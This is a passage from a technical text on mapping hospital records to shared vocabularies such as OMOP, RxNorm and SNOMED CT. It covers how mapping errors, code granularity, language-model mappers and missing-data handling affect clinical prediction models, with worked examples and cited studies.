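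The mapping work needs repeating when a new version of the vocabulary comes out. Dymshyts (2024) checked the 599 cohort definitions in OHDSI's phenotype library against later vocabulary releases and found changes in 343 of them. The releases had withdrawn standard status from 630 concepts that the definitions used. Changes in the mappings had also added 2,665 source codes to the definitions and removed 854. Another 114 concepts had moved to a different domain, which in OMOP moves their records to a different table.

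A vocabulary update can break a trained model in the same way. If the new release retires a concept the model uses, the next ETL run records the affected patients under its replacement, and the old input becomes zero for everyone. It is safer to store the vocabulary version with the model, and to remap the inputs and retest the model before moving to a new version. A later section covers routine checks on the mappings.

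### One-to-one, many-to-one, one-to-many and failed mappings

*Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues, 2018) gives all but the first of these examples, which come from OHDSI's mappings to SNOMED CT.

| Mapping | Source code | Shared code | Effect on a model's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | A06, amebiasis | 111910009, amebic infection | Same meaning under a new label |
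| Many-to-one | 250.30 and 250.31, diabetic coma in type 2 (or unspecified) and type 1 diabetes | 420662003, coma associated with diabetes | Two inputs merge |
| One-to-many | 250.03, uncontrolled type 1 diabetes | 46635009, type 1 diabetes, and 444073006, type 1 diabetes uncontrolled | One diagnosis fills two inputs |
| Failed | E10.3211, a form of diabetic eye disease | None at the time | The diagnosis disappears |

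Many-to-one mappings are often intentional, because merging local codes that mean the same thing gives the model one input with more data instead of several with less. But merging codes that differ in a way that matters, such as those for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, discards useful information. Merging also changes counts. When several local diagnosis codes from one visit map to the same shared code, PCORnet asks for a single record, with the local codes listed together in the raw field. A model that uses diagnosis counts would then count one diagnosis where the hospital recorded several.

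A one-to-many mapping increases the number of codes recorded and can split the model's weight for one diagnosis across several inputs. Suppose two shared codes always appear together at the training hospital, and the diagnosis behind them should have a weight of 0.8. Training usually penalises large weights, which tends to give each code a weight of 0.4. If a second hospital's ETL writes only one of the two codes, the model gives the diagnosis half its intended weight for the same patient.

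If the code for diabetic eye disease fails to map, a model that uses only the shared codes gets the same value for patients with and without the disease. Hripcsak's team found 57 type 1 diabetes codes with no match in OHDSI's vocabulary, all of them recent additions to ICD-10-CM. No doctor at their hospital had used the new codes yet, so no patient was affected. The gap would have affected patients at a site that converted its records a year later without updating the vocabulary.

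A count of unmapped codes also misses mappings that lose clinical meaning. ICD-10 has a code for evaluating a patient with chronic liver disease before a transplant. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* reports that this code's SNOMED CT match is "patient encounter status", because nothing closer exists. The code counts as mapped, but a model no longer receives a sign of very severe liver disease.

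### What mapping did to groups of patients

Hripcsak and colleagues tested how much these mismatches matter in practice. They took nine phenotype definitions, each a list of ICD-9-CM codes for a condition such as heart failure or appendicitis, and applied them to a database of more than five million patients in New York. Then they converted both the diagnoses and the code lists to SNOMED CT and compared the patients that each version selected. Both versions used the same patient records, so any difference came from the mapping or the translation of the lists.

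When experts translated the lists by hand, the selection of patients hardly changed. For four of the nine conditions, the SNOMED CT version selected exactly the right patients. It did worst on rheumatoid arthritis, missing 25 of 9,793 patients (0.26%). For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that 14% of recorded diagnosis codes are wrong. The hand translation took between an hour and two days per condition.

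Automatic translation did much worse. The original definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder included code 314.0 and excluded 314.00, but both map to the same SNOMED CT concept, so translating the list automatically added 1,359 wrong patients to the 14,547 right ones. For rheumatoid arthritis, automatically including each translated concept and everything below it in the SNOMED CT hierarchy added 25,151 wrong patients, more than twice the size of the true group.

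Later studies found the same causes of error, with worse results. *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index* rebuilt a widely used score of chronic illness in SNOMED CT. Its discrepancies came largely from ICD codes that shared one SNOMED CT code and from retired ICD codes with no mapping. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tried to replace each of 276 disease definitions, written in the Read codes of British general practice, with one SNOMED CT concept and its descendants. This was possible for 257. Only 29 replacements selected exactly the same patients as the originals, and 135 scored above 0.9 on F1, which combines the share of selected patients who are correct with the share of correct patients who are selected. Much of that loss comes from requiring a single concept, since some definitions cover several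 different diseases.

The reassuring figures from New York are for selecting patients, and they apply only partly to a model's inputs. A patient with heart failure usually has several heart failure codes, any one of which is enough for selection, so a single bad mapping rarely changes who is selected. A model with a separate input for each code lacks that protection, because every bad mapping alters an input. Hripcsak's team did not train a model on the two versions.

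### One drug at three levels

Drugs show most clearly how granularity, the specificity of a code, affects a model. As NLM's *RxNorm Term Types (TTY)* explains, an RxNorm ingredient is the active compound, a clinical drug adds the strength and dose form, and a branded drug adds the brand name. (NLM is the US National Library of Medicine, which maintains RxNorm.) The antibiotic azithromycin has a code at each of these levels. Suppose a research network holds 1,000 exposures to it, divided like this:

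| Level | RxNorm code | Meaning | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branded drug | 212446 | Zithromax 250 mg oral tablet | 150 |
| Clinical drug | 308460 | Azithromycin 250 mg oral tablet | 600 |
| Ingredient | 18631 | Azithromycin | 250 |

The division may have little to do with what patients took. PCORnet asks sites for the most specific code that their source data support, ranking branded drugs first and ingredients last. It also forbids codes that require information missing from the order. For the same tablet, a hospital whose software stores strengths and forms will send 308460, while one whose software stores only drug names will send 18631.

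If each code becomes its own input, the model has to learn the effect of azithromycin three times, with only 150 exposures for the branded tablet. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so that estimate is about 2.6 times as uncertain as one from all 1,000 exposures. Many pipelines also discard rare codes. A cut-off of 200 exposures drops the branded code, and the model then treats those patients as if they had never had the drug. The worst case is a model trained at a hospital that sends only 308460 and then used at one that sends only 18631, where its azithromycin input is always zero. A later section describes a real case of this, involving vancomycin codes in a six-site kidney-injury study.

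Rolling up solves the problem by replacing each code with a broader one. RxNorm links 212446 and 308460 to the ingredient 18631, so after the roll-up the network has one input with 1,000 exposures. Gronsbell and colleagues remove duplicates again after rolling up, because records that differed before, such as a branded and a generic code for the same order, may now be identical.

Rolling drugs up to their ingredients discards strength, dose form and brand. Brand seldom matters to a prediction, but form can matter a great deal. Injected vancomycin can damage the kidneys, but when doctors give it by mouth for a bowel infection, very little reaches the blood. Both forms roll up to the same ingredient, so a kidney-injury model would learn an average of a harmful exposure and a nearly harmless one. Its risk estimates would be too high at a hospital that treats many bowel infections.

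An intermediate level can avoid this. RxNorm has codes for an ingredient with its dose form but no strength, such as 370976 for azithromycin oral tablets. Analysts can also pair the ingredient with the route of administration, which PCORnet stores in its own field. But sites code ambiguous routes as "other", such as when an order says only "injection", which could mean under the skin or into a muscle.

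The one-to-many problem also arises for products with several ingredients. Augmentin contains amoxicillin and clavulanate, so rolling it up to ingredients turns one prescription into two exposures. A model that uses the number of drugs as a sign of frailty would count Augmentin twice.

### How far to roll up

Gronsbell and colleagues give rules of thumb for the other kinds of data. They group ICD diagnoses into PheCodes, a set of 1,875 disease categories, and procedures into CCS categories. For drugs, they recommend using the ingredient unless the study needs the dose. For laboratory tests, they use broader entries in LOINC's hierarchy, but only to record which tests a patient had. Combining the results first requires expert input and unit conversion. For example, a count of creatinine tests can safely combine 2160-0 and 14682-9, the two codes from the first section, but an average of their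 values would mix mg/dL with µmol/L.

Broad categories make sites look more alike, but they also hide detail that a model could use. In a 2020 experiment, researchers measured how this loss of detail affects predictions by expressing the same patients' diagnoses in six ways: ICD-9, ICD-10, two versions of CCS, PheCodes, and UMLS, a very large thesaurus that links medical vocabularies. The diagnoses came from Cerner HealthFacts, a large American database. On each version, they trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's history in sequence, to predict heart failure in patients with diabetes and, as a separate task, pancreatic cancer.

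The finer vocabularies generally did better. With logistic regression, UMLS gave the best results on both tasks, with an AUROC of 0.81 on each. With the neural network, UMLS was best for pancreatic cancer, at 0.82, but PheCodes narrowly beat it for heart failure, 0.859 to 0.856. The heart failure result suggests that the 1,875 categories in PheCodes can be enough for some predictions.

The experiment could not show the benefit of rolling up, because the models were not tested at a hospital with different coding habits. *Predicting Adverse Events Across Changing Electronic Health Record Systems* comes closer, because it tested models across a switch between EHR systems that changed the local codes. Adding UMLS concepts to the local codes improved predictions of death in hospital and of long stays. Since a shared vocabulary can help when codes change and fine detail can help when they don't,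 a reasonable approach is to train models at two levels of detail and compare them at a site not used for training.

### Two Kaiser Permanente sites that coded differently

Hospitals can map every record to the same code system and still use the codes differently. Shi and colleagues tested this at two sites that should have used them similarly. Kaiser Permanente Washington and Kaiser Permanente Northwest are neighbouring parts of one organisation, and both had already converted their data to the common data model of Sentinel, the FDA's safety network. The study covered 138,706 patients with diabetes, aged 50 or over, from 2011 to 2022. The two groups had the same average age and nearly the same burden of chronic disease.

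The two sites' coding still differed significantly for 8,348 of 65,935 codes (13%) after adjustment for age, sex, insulin use and other illness. For 6,830 codes, one site's rate was more than five times the other's. When the team combined codes into 2,523 clinical groups, a test borrowed from genetics still found differences in 39% of them.

Cataract is the clearest example. The two sites used cataract codes at almost the same overall rate, with a ratio of 1.03, but they chose different ones:

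| ICD-10 code | Washington | Northwest |
|---|---|---|
| Z98.41, cataract removed, right eye | 3,950 | 199 |
| H26.493, other secondary cataract, both eyes | 3,952 | 636 |
| H26.40, unspecified secondary cataract | 561 | 1,144 |
| Z96.1, artificial lens present | 35,888 | 44,526 |

This was because Washington's patients often saw eye doctors outside the organisation, who needed specific codes to get paid. Outside providers generated 47% of ophthalmology codes in Washington and less than 1% in Northwest. A model trained on Washington's data that relied on Z98.41 to recognise past cataract surgery would miss most such patients in Northwest.

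Shi and colleagues corrected the difference with a method borrowed from machine translation, which needs no patient records to leave either site. Each site counts how often each pair of codes occurs in the same patients' records. The method then compares each count with what chance would produce, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ C(a, b) × D / (C(a) × C(b)) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of times codes a and b occur together, C(a) and C(b) are the totals for each code, and D is the grand total. Suppose D is 10,000, C(a) is 200 and C(b) is 500. We would expect the codes to occur together 200 × 500 / 10,000 = 10 times by chance. If they occur together 40 times, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

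Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then compresses each code's row of PMI values into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Codes that appear near the same other codes get similar embeddings. For example, the codes for lens fragments in the right eye and in an unspecified eye should both appear near codes for cataract surgery.

The embeddings from the two sites cannot be compared directly, because each site's calculation produces its own axes. The main version of the method looks for the rotation R that makes W × R closest to N, where W and N hold the embeddings from Washington and Northwest, with one code per row. Rotation preserves the distances between Washington's codes. In this study it raised the average similarity between codes in the same clinical group from 0.046 to 0.270.

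The last step compares each Washington code with the Northwest codes in the same clinical group, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). It keeps the closest match, or every match above a threshold. The resulting mapping matrix has a row for each Washington code and a column for each Northwest code, and it converts Washington's records into Northwest's coding style.

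For cataract, the matrix mostly mapped specific codes to vaguer ones, such as lens fragments in the right eye to lens fragments in an unspecified eye. When the method kept only the closest match, it also made the obvious mistake of mapping "cataract removed" for the left, right and unspecified eye all to "right eye", because Northwest rarely used the unspecified code. Keeping several matches avoids this error.

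To check the matrix, the team trained a classifier to predict a patient's site from the cataract codes. If the sites code alike, it should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.715 before the mapping and 0.586 after, and two other versions of the method lowered it to 0.556 and 0.533.

This check has a serious weakness, because a mapping that gave each Washington patient the cataract codes of a random Northwest patient would score about 0.5 and destroy all the information in the patient's own codes. The mapping may also erase real differences in care, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. If one site has a specialist clinic that the other lacks, the method still has to match its codes to something. The team did not train a model to predict patient outcomes, so the study shows that the sites became harder to tell apart, but not that a risk model would transfer better. The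 sites were also as similar as two sites are likely to be, and the researchers expect larger differences between Kaiser and other organisations.

### Language models as mappers

Expert review is the slow part of mapping, and researchers have tested language models to shorten it. The Israeli network in *Kineret* had some descriptions in Hebrew and a national extension of ICD-9-CM that Usagi could not process. Its language-based model mapped about 85% of the terms to OMOP with an accuracy above 0.9, and experts mapped the rest by hand. If there were 10,000 terms, up to 850 of the 8,500 automatic mappings could still be wrong. The harm would depend on which mappings were wrong, since a wrong code for a routine blood test affects far more rows than a wrong code for a rare one.

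Adams, Perkins and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Digital Health Barriers Through a Large Language Model–Based Tool*, built a tool that matches each local term to the OMOP concept with the closest GPT-3 embedding. They tested it on 76 terms from trials on pain and opioid addiction, against the judgment of two informatics experts. With a minimum similarity of 0.85, the tool found all the correct matches, and 98.6% of the matches it accepted were correct. With a minimum of 0.99, every accepted match was correct, but the tool found only 66% of the correct matches.

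Those scores are high partly because the terms were easy. Many were questionnaire items such as "Not Hispanic or Latino", which has an exact counterpart in LOINC. The paper also describes a doubtful match as a success. The tool matched "chest pain during physical activity" to "exercise-induced angina", which is chest pain caused by a shortage of blood to the heart, but asthma or a strained muscle can also cause chest pain during exertion. If a risk model were trained on this mapping, its training data would record heart disease in patients who had only reported a symptom.

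Other evaluations separate the search for candidate codes from the final choice. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, a search engine retrieved possible matches for 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions, and 33 language models then each picked a code from a classification used in primary care. Twenty-eight models had F1 scores above 0.8, and ten scored above 0.85. Improving the search raised scores by up to four points, since a model choosing from a list is unlikely to pick a code that is not on it. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, which tested GPT-4o on terms from four hospital networks, scored both the tool's first choice and its first five. The first five are relevant when an expert makes the final decision, whereas unsupervised mapping uses only the first.

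A tool can look much more accurate than it is when the test terms resemble the training terms. *Metadata harmonization from biological datasets with language models* trained versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to standardise cancer terms. The models were right on 90% to 96% of terms in their training dictionary and 12% to 17% of other terms. Newer models have far more medical knowledge, but their training data may still not include a hospital's own abbreviations.

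Writing a complete list of codes for a study is harder than matching a single term. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, only 113 of 477 code mappings agreed with the experts' lists. In 268 of the 364 errors, the model left out codes that the experts had included. Another 62 errors used the wrong coding system. These were mostly valid SNOMED CT and RxNorm codes where the reference lists used OMOP's own identifiers, so a lookup table could probably correct many of them. Only five codes were malformed or did not exist. Omissions are harder to catch than invented codes because a reviewer who checks only the listed codes won't see what is missing.

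All of these scores measure only how well codes match other codes. Adams and colleagues, for instance, did not train a prediction model on the data their tool mapped, so the effect of its errors on predictions is unknown.

### Aligning American and Taiwanese records

In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used mappings from a language model in a prediction model. They trained a foundation model, a large model that learns general patterns before specific tasks, on about three million patients from Taiwan and two million from the United States. It reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes and learns to predict the next one. Taiwan's insurance system has its own codes for drugs and procedures, so without a mapping the same drug would have one code in the American data and hundreds of different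 codes in the Taiwanese data.

The team mapped codes using official crosswalks first, then a language model, then fuzzy text matching, and left any unmatched codes unchanged. Each code kept the first mapping found, so the less reliable methods handled only the codes that earlier methods had missed. The team built the mapping table once and used it for both training and testing, so each code had the same meaning in both.

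The team sent about 4,700 codes to Claude Haiku 4.5 and instructed it to return the best match, a confidence level and a short reason for each, but no match for administrative charges such as ward fees. This took about 15 minutes and cost $11. The team discarded low-confidence answers and kept 3,475 procedure mappings from roughly 3,500 candidates, so the filter seems to have rejected very little. The model assigned the confidence levels itself, and the procedure included no expert review.

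Across all the steps, 114,652 Taiwanese codes became 24,773 international ones. Most of the reduction came from drugs, where 85,245 billing codes became 3,566 codes in ATC, an international drug classification. In this many-to-one mapping, any differences in strength or brand between the billing codes mostly disappear.

The team then tested the model on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of 6,739 patients at Stanford Medicine. Most of the benchmark's codes are in SNOMED CT, RxNorm and the procedure vocabulary CPT. More than 20% of the codes did not match the training data, so the team translated them with official tables where it could and otherwise chose the code with the most similar description. The model then predicted six new diagnoses, including lupus and pancreatic cancer, given 1 to 128 positive examples of each. At nearly every number of examples, it had a higher AUROC than CLMBR, an earlier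 model of similar size trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients.

That is a strong result for a model from other health systems, but it does not measure the effect of the mapping, because the two models also differed in their training data and design. Sun and colleagues also did not run their model on EHRSHOT with the codes left unaligned.

A second experiment has the same gap. With no pretraining, a smaller version of the model averaged an AUROC of 0.884 on 11 disease predictions for American patients. Pretraining on Taiwanese records alone raised this to 0.898, pretraining on a small set of American records, repeated many times, raised it to 0.910, and pretraining on a mixture of the two raised it to 0.912. The Taiwanese records clearly helped, but every version used aligned codes, and both countries record diagnoses in ICD, so some of the benefit might have come without the new mappings.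 Measuring the effect of the alignment itself would require training the same model on the same patients with the original codes. Other researchers avoid mapping by using models that read each code's description as text, which a later section covers.

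## Recording what is missing

Converted data can have a gap because a local code has no match in the shared vocabulary or because no doctor ordered the test. The first is a fault in the conversion, but the second may be a sign that the patient looked well. A model can treat the two differently only if the shared tables distinguish them, which the common data models do for some kinds of data but not others.

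### What an empty cell can mean

PCORnet has four rules for recording missing values in fields with a fixed list of answers. They draw on HL7's "null flavours", codes that give the reason a value is absent. The table shows how the rules apply to the field that records where a patient was before admission.

| In the hospital's own system | In the PCORnet table |
|---|---|
| There is no such field | Null (an empty cell) |
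| The field exists, but it is blank | NI, no information |
| The clerk chose "unknown" | UN, unknown |
| The entry is "Annex B", which matches nothing on PCORnet's list | OT, other |

A column of nulls therefore suggests that the hospital does not collect the information, while a column of NIs suggests that staff skip the form. OT is harder to interpret because, as with units, it can include values that a site has not mapped yet. At a site halfway through its mapping, most patients may have OT in a field, and a model with an input for OT would partly learn to recognise the site. The next section covers the separate problems with unknown race and ethnicity.

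These codes help only if the analyst handles them as missing values. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which describes a dementia risk score, notes that the UK Biobank research database stores "Do not know" and "Prefer not to answer" as ordinary field values. A model could treat them as real answers.

PCORnet's four rules do not cover numbers or dates. If the numeric result in a creatinine row is blank, the source may have been blank, the laboratory may have reported text such as "sample clotted", or the ETL may have failed to read the number. Blank dates are also ambiguous. Some source systems give every open-ended record a dummy end date, such as one in the year 4700, and PCORnet tells sites to replace these with nulls. A drug order with no end date could then be one that the doctor left open or one from a hospital that never records end dates.

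An absent row carries even less information. OMOP stores a row for each event, so a patient with no row for heart failure may not have the disease, may never have been examined for it, or may have a diagnosis that the ETL did not convert. If a site keeps its unmapped records under the code 0, they provide some evidence of the third case, but analysts have to look for it. Absent rows are just as ambiguous in PCORnet, because its null flavours only describe fields in rows that exist.

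Analysts usually build a model's inputs by writing 1 for a patient who has a code and 0 for one who doesn't. A 0 for diabetes could then mean that the patient doesn't have diabetes or that nobody recorded it, and the data don't show which. *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* (Han, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a laboratory test that was ordered but has no result, where the gap is at least visible.

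PCORnet's ENROLLMENT table lists the periods in which a site expects to have a patient's complete records, often because an insurer covered the patient. If the data show no care in such a period, the care probably did not happen. OMOP's OBSERVATION_PERIOD table has a similar purpose. Neither table helps with failed conversions, because a patient whose vancomycin code did not map looks untreated even if the enrolment data are perfect.

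### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes them more or less likely to be missing. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give a hospital example of each type:

- *Missing completely at random*: the gap has nothing to do with the patient. A laboratory technician forgets to record a result.
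- *Missing at random*: the chance of a gap depends only on facts that the record contains. Staff skip the height measurement more often for patients of a certain weight and sex, and both of those are in the record.
- *Missing not at random*: the chance of a gap depends on something the record lacks, often the missing value itself. A doctor does not measure lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, because the doctor expects it to be normal.

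Few gaps in hospital records are completely random. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) trained models to predict which values were missing in MIMIC-II, an intensive-care database, from the patients' other data. The AUROC ranged from 0.69 to nearly 1, and was above 0.84 for seven of the nine variables with gaps. For example, patients with no bilirubin result were much more likely to have no sodium result. These results rule out complete randomness for most of the variables, but they cannot show whether a gap also depends on the missing value itself, because nobody recorded that value.

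### Informative and structural gaps

Missingness is informative when the absence of a value carries information about the patient, as when doctors mainly test people they are worried about. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the timing of test requests predicted death within three years better than the results did.

The fact that a patient was tested can be more informative when the test is rare. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) examined the records of 707 patients at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist Hospital. All had a blood pressure reading, but 57% had no result for haemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood sugar over recent months) and 99% had none for C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation). Someone had a reason to test the six patients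 with a C-reactive protein result, and that reason is informative regardless of the value measured.

Structural missingness occurs when the source system or the conversion leaves a variable empty for a whole site. For example, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, built models of antibiotic resistance from the records of four American health systems. Three supplied vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, but UT Southwestern supplied none. Because the values are missing for every patient there, the gap carries no information about how ill those patients were.

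Informative gaps can also change meaning over time. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) gives an example from emergency medicine, where staff may skip a measurement if an accident victim looks stable. A model can learn that a missing value is a good sign. If the hospital later makes the measurement routine, the model loses that sign, even though the patients are no different.

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) presents a neural network meant to withstand such changes by learning to predict which values are missing and the time between measurements, as well as survival. It outperformed models that ignore the pattern of measurement, both in general and when that pattern changed. But the test data came from MIMIC-III, which covers one hospital, so the result does not show that the method works across hospitals that convert their records differently.

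### What each treatment assumes

Most models need a value in every cell, and each common way of filling an empty cell relies on an assumption about why the value is missing. The last column of the table shows what happens when the gap is structural.

| Treatment | Assumption | If the variable is empty for a whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for an absent code | No record means no event | Every patient looks untreated or undiagnosed |
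| Last value carried forward | The value has not changed since the last measurement | There is no earlier value, so the gap remains |
| Mean or mode | A patient without a value is typical | Every patient gets the same value |
| Missingness indicator, an extra input for "no value" | Staff skip the measurement for the same reasons everywhere | Every patient looks like someone whom doctors chose not to test |
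| A direction that a decision tree learns for gaps | Patients with gaps resemble the training patients with gaps | Every patient takes the same branch |

Zero is a reasonable value for a count of past events but a bad one for the time since an event. If a patient has never had antibiotics, zero days since the last dose would mean a dose today. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues enter 99,999 days instead, so these patients rank as having gone the longest without antibiotics. They also constrain their models so that a longer time since the last antibiotic never raises the predicted risk of resistance.

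Filling gaps with the mean, or with the most common value for categorical data, gives many patients the same value and hides the differences between them. A variant fills in a normal result, on the assumption that a doctor would have ordered the test if anything had seemed wrong. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, an article on lactate testing in sepsis, warns that this probably introduces bias. The assumption fails most for patients whom doctors under-test, because their abnormal results are never recorded and the model receives normal ones instead.

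More elaborate methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other data. Regression imputation makes one estimate per missing value. Multiple imputation makes several that vary at random, fits a model to each completed dataset and combines the models. Both work best if the values are missing at random, because the recorded data contain what is needed to estimate them only in that case.

### How a learned direction fails

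Many risk models use gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. XGBoost, a popular version, accepts missing values. At each split, it tries sending patients who lack the value down each branch and keeps the direction that fits the training data better.

Suppose a model has a single tree that splits on creatinine at 1.5 mg/dL, and Hospital A supplies 1,000 training patients:

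| Creatinine at Hospital A | Patients | Had the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or below | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Above 1.5 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not tested | 400 | 8 | 2% |

The untested patients resemble the low-creatinine group, so the model puts them in the same branch. That branch now has 900 patients and 33 outcomes, a risk of 3.7%. Hospital B has the same mix of patients and tests the same kinds of people, but its ETL has mapped none of the creatinine results. All its patients therefore go into the low-risk branch and get a predicted risk of 3.7%, although their true average risk is 6.3%. For patients with high creatinine, whose true risk is 30%, the prediction is about an eighth of what it should be.

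A missingness indicator would do even worse, giving everyone at Hospital B a risk of 2%. A pattern sub-model, which fits a separate model for each combination of available inputs, would do the same because its model for patients without creatinine is trained only on the 400 patients whom Hospital A's doctors chose not to test.

The average prediction is correct if the analyst removes creatinine from all 1,000 training patients and refits the model, which then predicts 6.3% for everyone. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues took this approach with their pooled models, dropping every block of inputs that was absent at one of the hospitals and keeping 610 of 677 columns. None of the 23 models they released uses a vital sign, so the three hospitals that have vital signs cannot use them. Building two versions of the model, with and without the variable, would avoid this loss. The American Heart Association's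 PREVENT equations for heart disease and stroke do something similar, using haemoglobin A1c only in an optional add-on. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* reports that several of the cohorts used to develop the equations had no haemoglobin A1c for anyone.

### An unmapped drug

An analyst can drop an empty column only if they know it is empty, but an absent drug code usually becomes a zero, which looks like a real value.

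Suppose doctors give a drug to 10% of patients. The risk of the outcome is 20% for patients on the drug and 5% for the others, perhaps because the drug marks a more serious illness. A model trained at the first site learns these two risks. The second site has identical patients, but its code for the drug is unmapped, so every patient reads as untreated. For each 1,000 patients at the second site:

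| | Patients | Outcomes | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug | 100 | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Not on the drug | 900 | 45 | 5% | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% | 5% |

The model predicts 50 outcomes when 65 occur, and it underestimates the risk of treated patients by a factor of four. It gives every patient the same prediction, so its AUROC is 0.5, down from 0.61 at the first site. The overall calibration error is only 1.5 percentage points, which a reviewer could easily attribute to slightly sicker patients.

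The fourfold underestimate affects some groups more than others if the sites serve different populations. Suppose 60% of group X and 20% of everyone else use the second site. If drug use and risks are the same in both groups, the underestimate affects 6% of group X (60% of the 10% on the drug) and 2% of everyone else.

The same gap appears in alerts. If the hospitals send an alert for any predicted risk above 10%, the alerts catch 20 of every 65 outcomes at the first site (31%) and none at the second. Across both sites, they catch 12% of outcomes in group X and 25% in everyone else. The model has no input for group membership, and the ETL treats every patient at a site alike. A subgroup audit would therefore detect the unfairness but not its cause, which a count of drug exposures at each site would show immediately.

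An analyst who knows that the drug is unmapped can use a model without that input, which predicts 6.5% for everyone. This makes the average prediction correct, but treated patients' predicted risk is still a third of their true risk.

Other codes in a record may also indicate which one is missing. For example, a patient with codes for obesity and high glucose but none for diabetes may well have an unrecorded diagnosis. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to restore codes they had hidden in fairly complete records. The method was about 2% better than the alternatives at recovering hidden codes, but predictions from the repaired records improved by only about 0.5%. It also needs complete records to learn from. When a code is absent because nobody mapped it, mapping it takes less work and is more accurate than inferring it.

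### Measured effects on accuracy

Digitale and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons, using the records of 886 children on ventilators in intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco. In these records, 18.2% of the cells were empty. The researchers filled every gap to get a complete dataset, then deleted values so that they knew what each missing value had been. The deletions followed five patterns, from completely random to strongly not at random, and left about half, the same or twice the original share of gaps. Repeating each combination 20 times gave 300 datasets. The models predicted whether a child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later and, as a second task, the child's blood pressure.

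Carrying the last value forward recovered the deleted values best and generally gave the best predictions. Its predictive advantage over the other imputation methods was small, averaging 1.28% (range −0.07% to 7.2%). The amount of missing data mattered more than the pattern.

Mean imputation was the least accurate method at recovering missing values, but boosted trees that used it predicted extubation almost as well as with the best method. Mean imputation did less well with LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak inputs. This is probably because a tree can isolate the repeated average and use it as a sign that nobody took the measurement, which a linear model cannot easily do. The trees' built-in handling of missing values also came close to the best method on this task.

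These conditions favoured carrying values forward, because intensive-care staff measure often and the researchers had filled some of the original gaps with the nearest recorded value. The method still performed best when they checked only the cells that originally had real values. A clinic that sees patients once a year would be a harder test. The experiment also used one hospital and the same pattern of gaps in training and testing, so it could not show what happens when a variable is missing at a new site.

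Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, let the pattern of missing data change between training and testing. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation, and deleted 10%, 20% or 50% of the values of one input. They concluded that if values will be missing at deployment, developers should use the same imputation method in development, validation and deployment. Mixing methods damaged calibration or gave a misleading estimate of performance. If staff must enter every value before the model makes a prediction, multiple imputation during development and validation was the better choice.

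In multi-site work, each site's ETL can fill gaps in its own way. If one hospital writes zeros and another writes averages before the data reach the analyst, the methods no longer match, and no one may know. Refitting the imputation on the new data helped when the pattern of gaps changed, but some bias remained. When the gaps depended on both the missing value and the outcome, every method gave biased estimates of how the model would perform with complete data.

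Other results seem to depend on which patients were studied. *Mission imputable* compared six imputation strategies on two datasets. In a general screening population, multiple imputation raised sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds, by up to 26 percentage points. In MIMIC-IV, which covers intensive care, imputation did no better than deleting patients with missing data. The paper attributes this to informative missingness. Deleting incomplete records in that dataset keeps the patients whom staff monitored most closely, and a model that scores well on them may not do as well on the rest.

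Evidence on missingness indicators is also mixed. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* cites a study in which they raised AUROC, and notes that they help more when the gaps are more informative. But in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, which predicted catheter-related bloodstream infections, three methods performed about the same with and without indicators. One explanation is that an indicator helps only if it adds information the other inputs lack. Digitale and colleagues left indicators out because they can become unreliable when hospital practice changes.

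Even when indicators work, they can create a feedback loop. If doctors know that ordering a test raises the predicted risk, they may order it differently. A sepsis model's prediction may also reflect little more than the suspicion that led the doctor to order the test.

Most of these comparisons artificially delete known values so that researchers can check the imputed values against the true ones. These deletions may not resemble a doctor's decision to skip a test, a limitation that *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* acknowledges about its own benchmark. That benchmark also did not use data from outside hospitals.

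### Measured effects on subgroups

Some groups often have more missing data than others. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* cites a national study of low-income adults in American states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Among those who should have had cholesterol monitoring, 72.6% of the uninsured received it, compared with 93.7% of the insured. In a test of PREVENT at one large academic health system, 52% of cholesterol values were missing and only 31% of eligible patients had complete data. Calibration was worst for Medicaid patients and those from the most deprived neighbourhoods. Imputation may have contributed to this, but the equations may also fit these patients less well when their data are complete.

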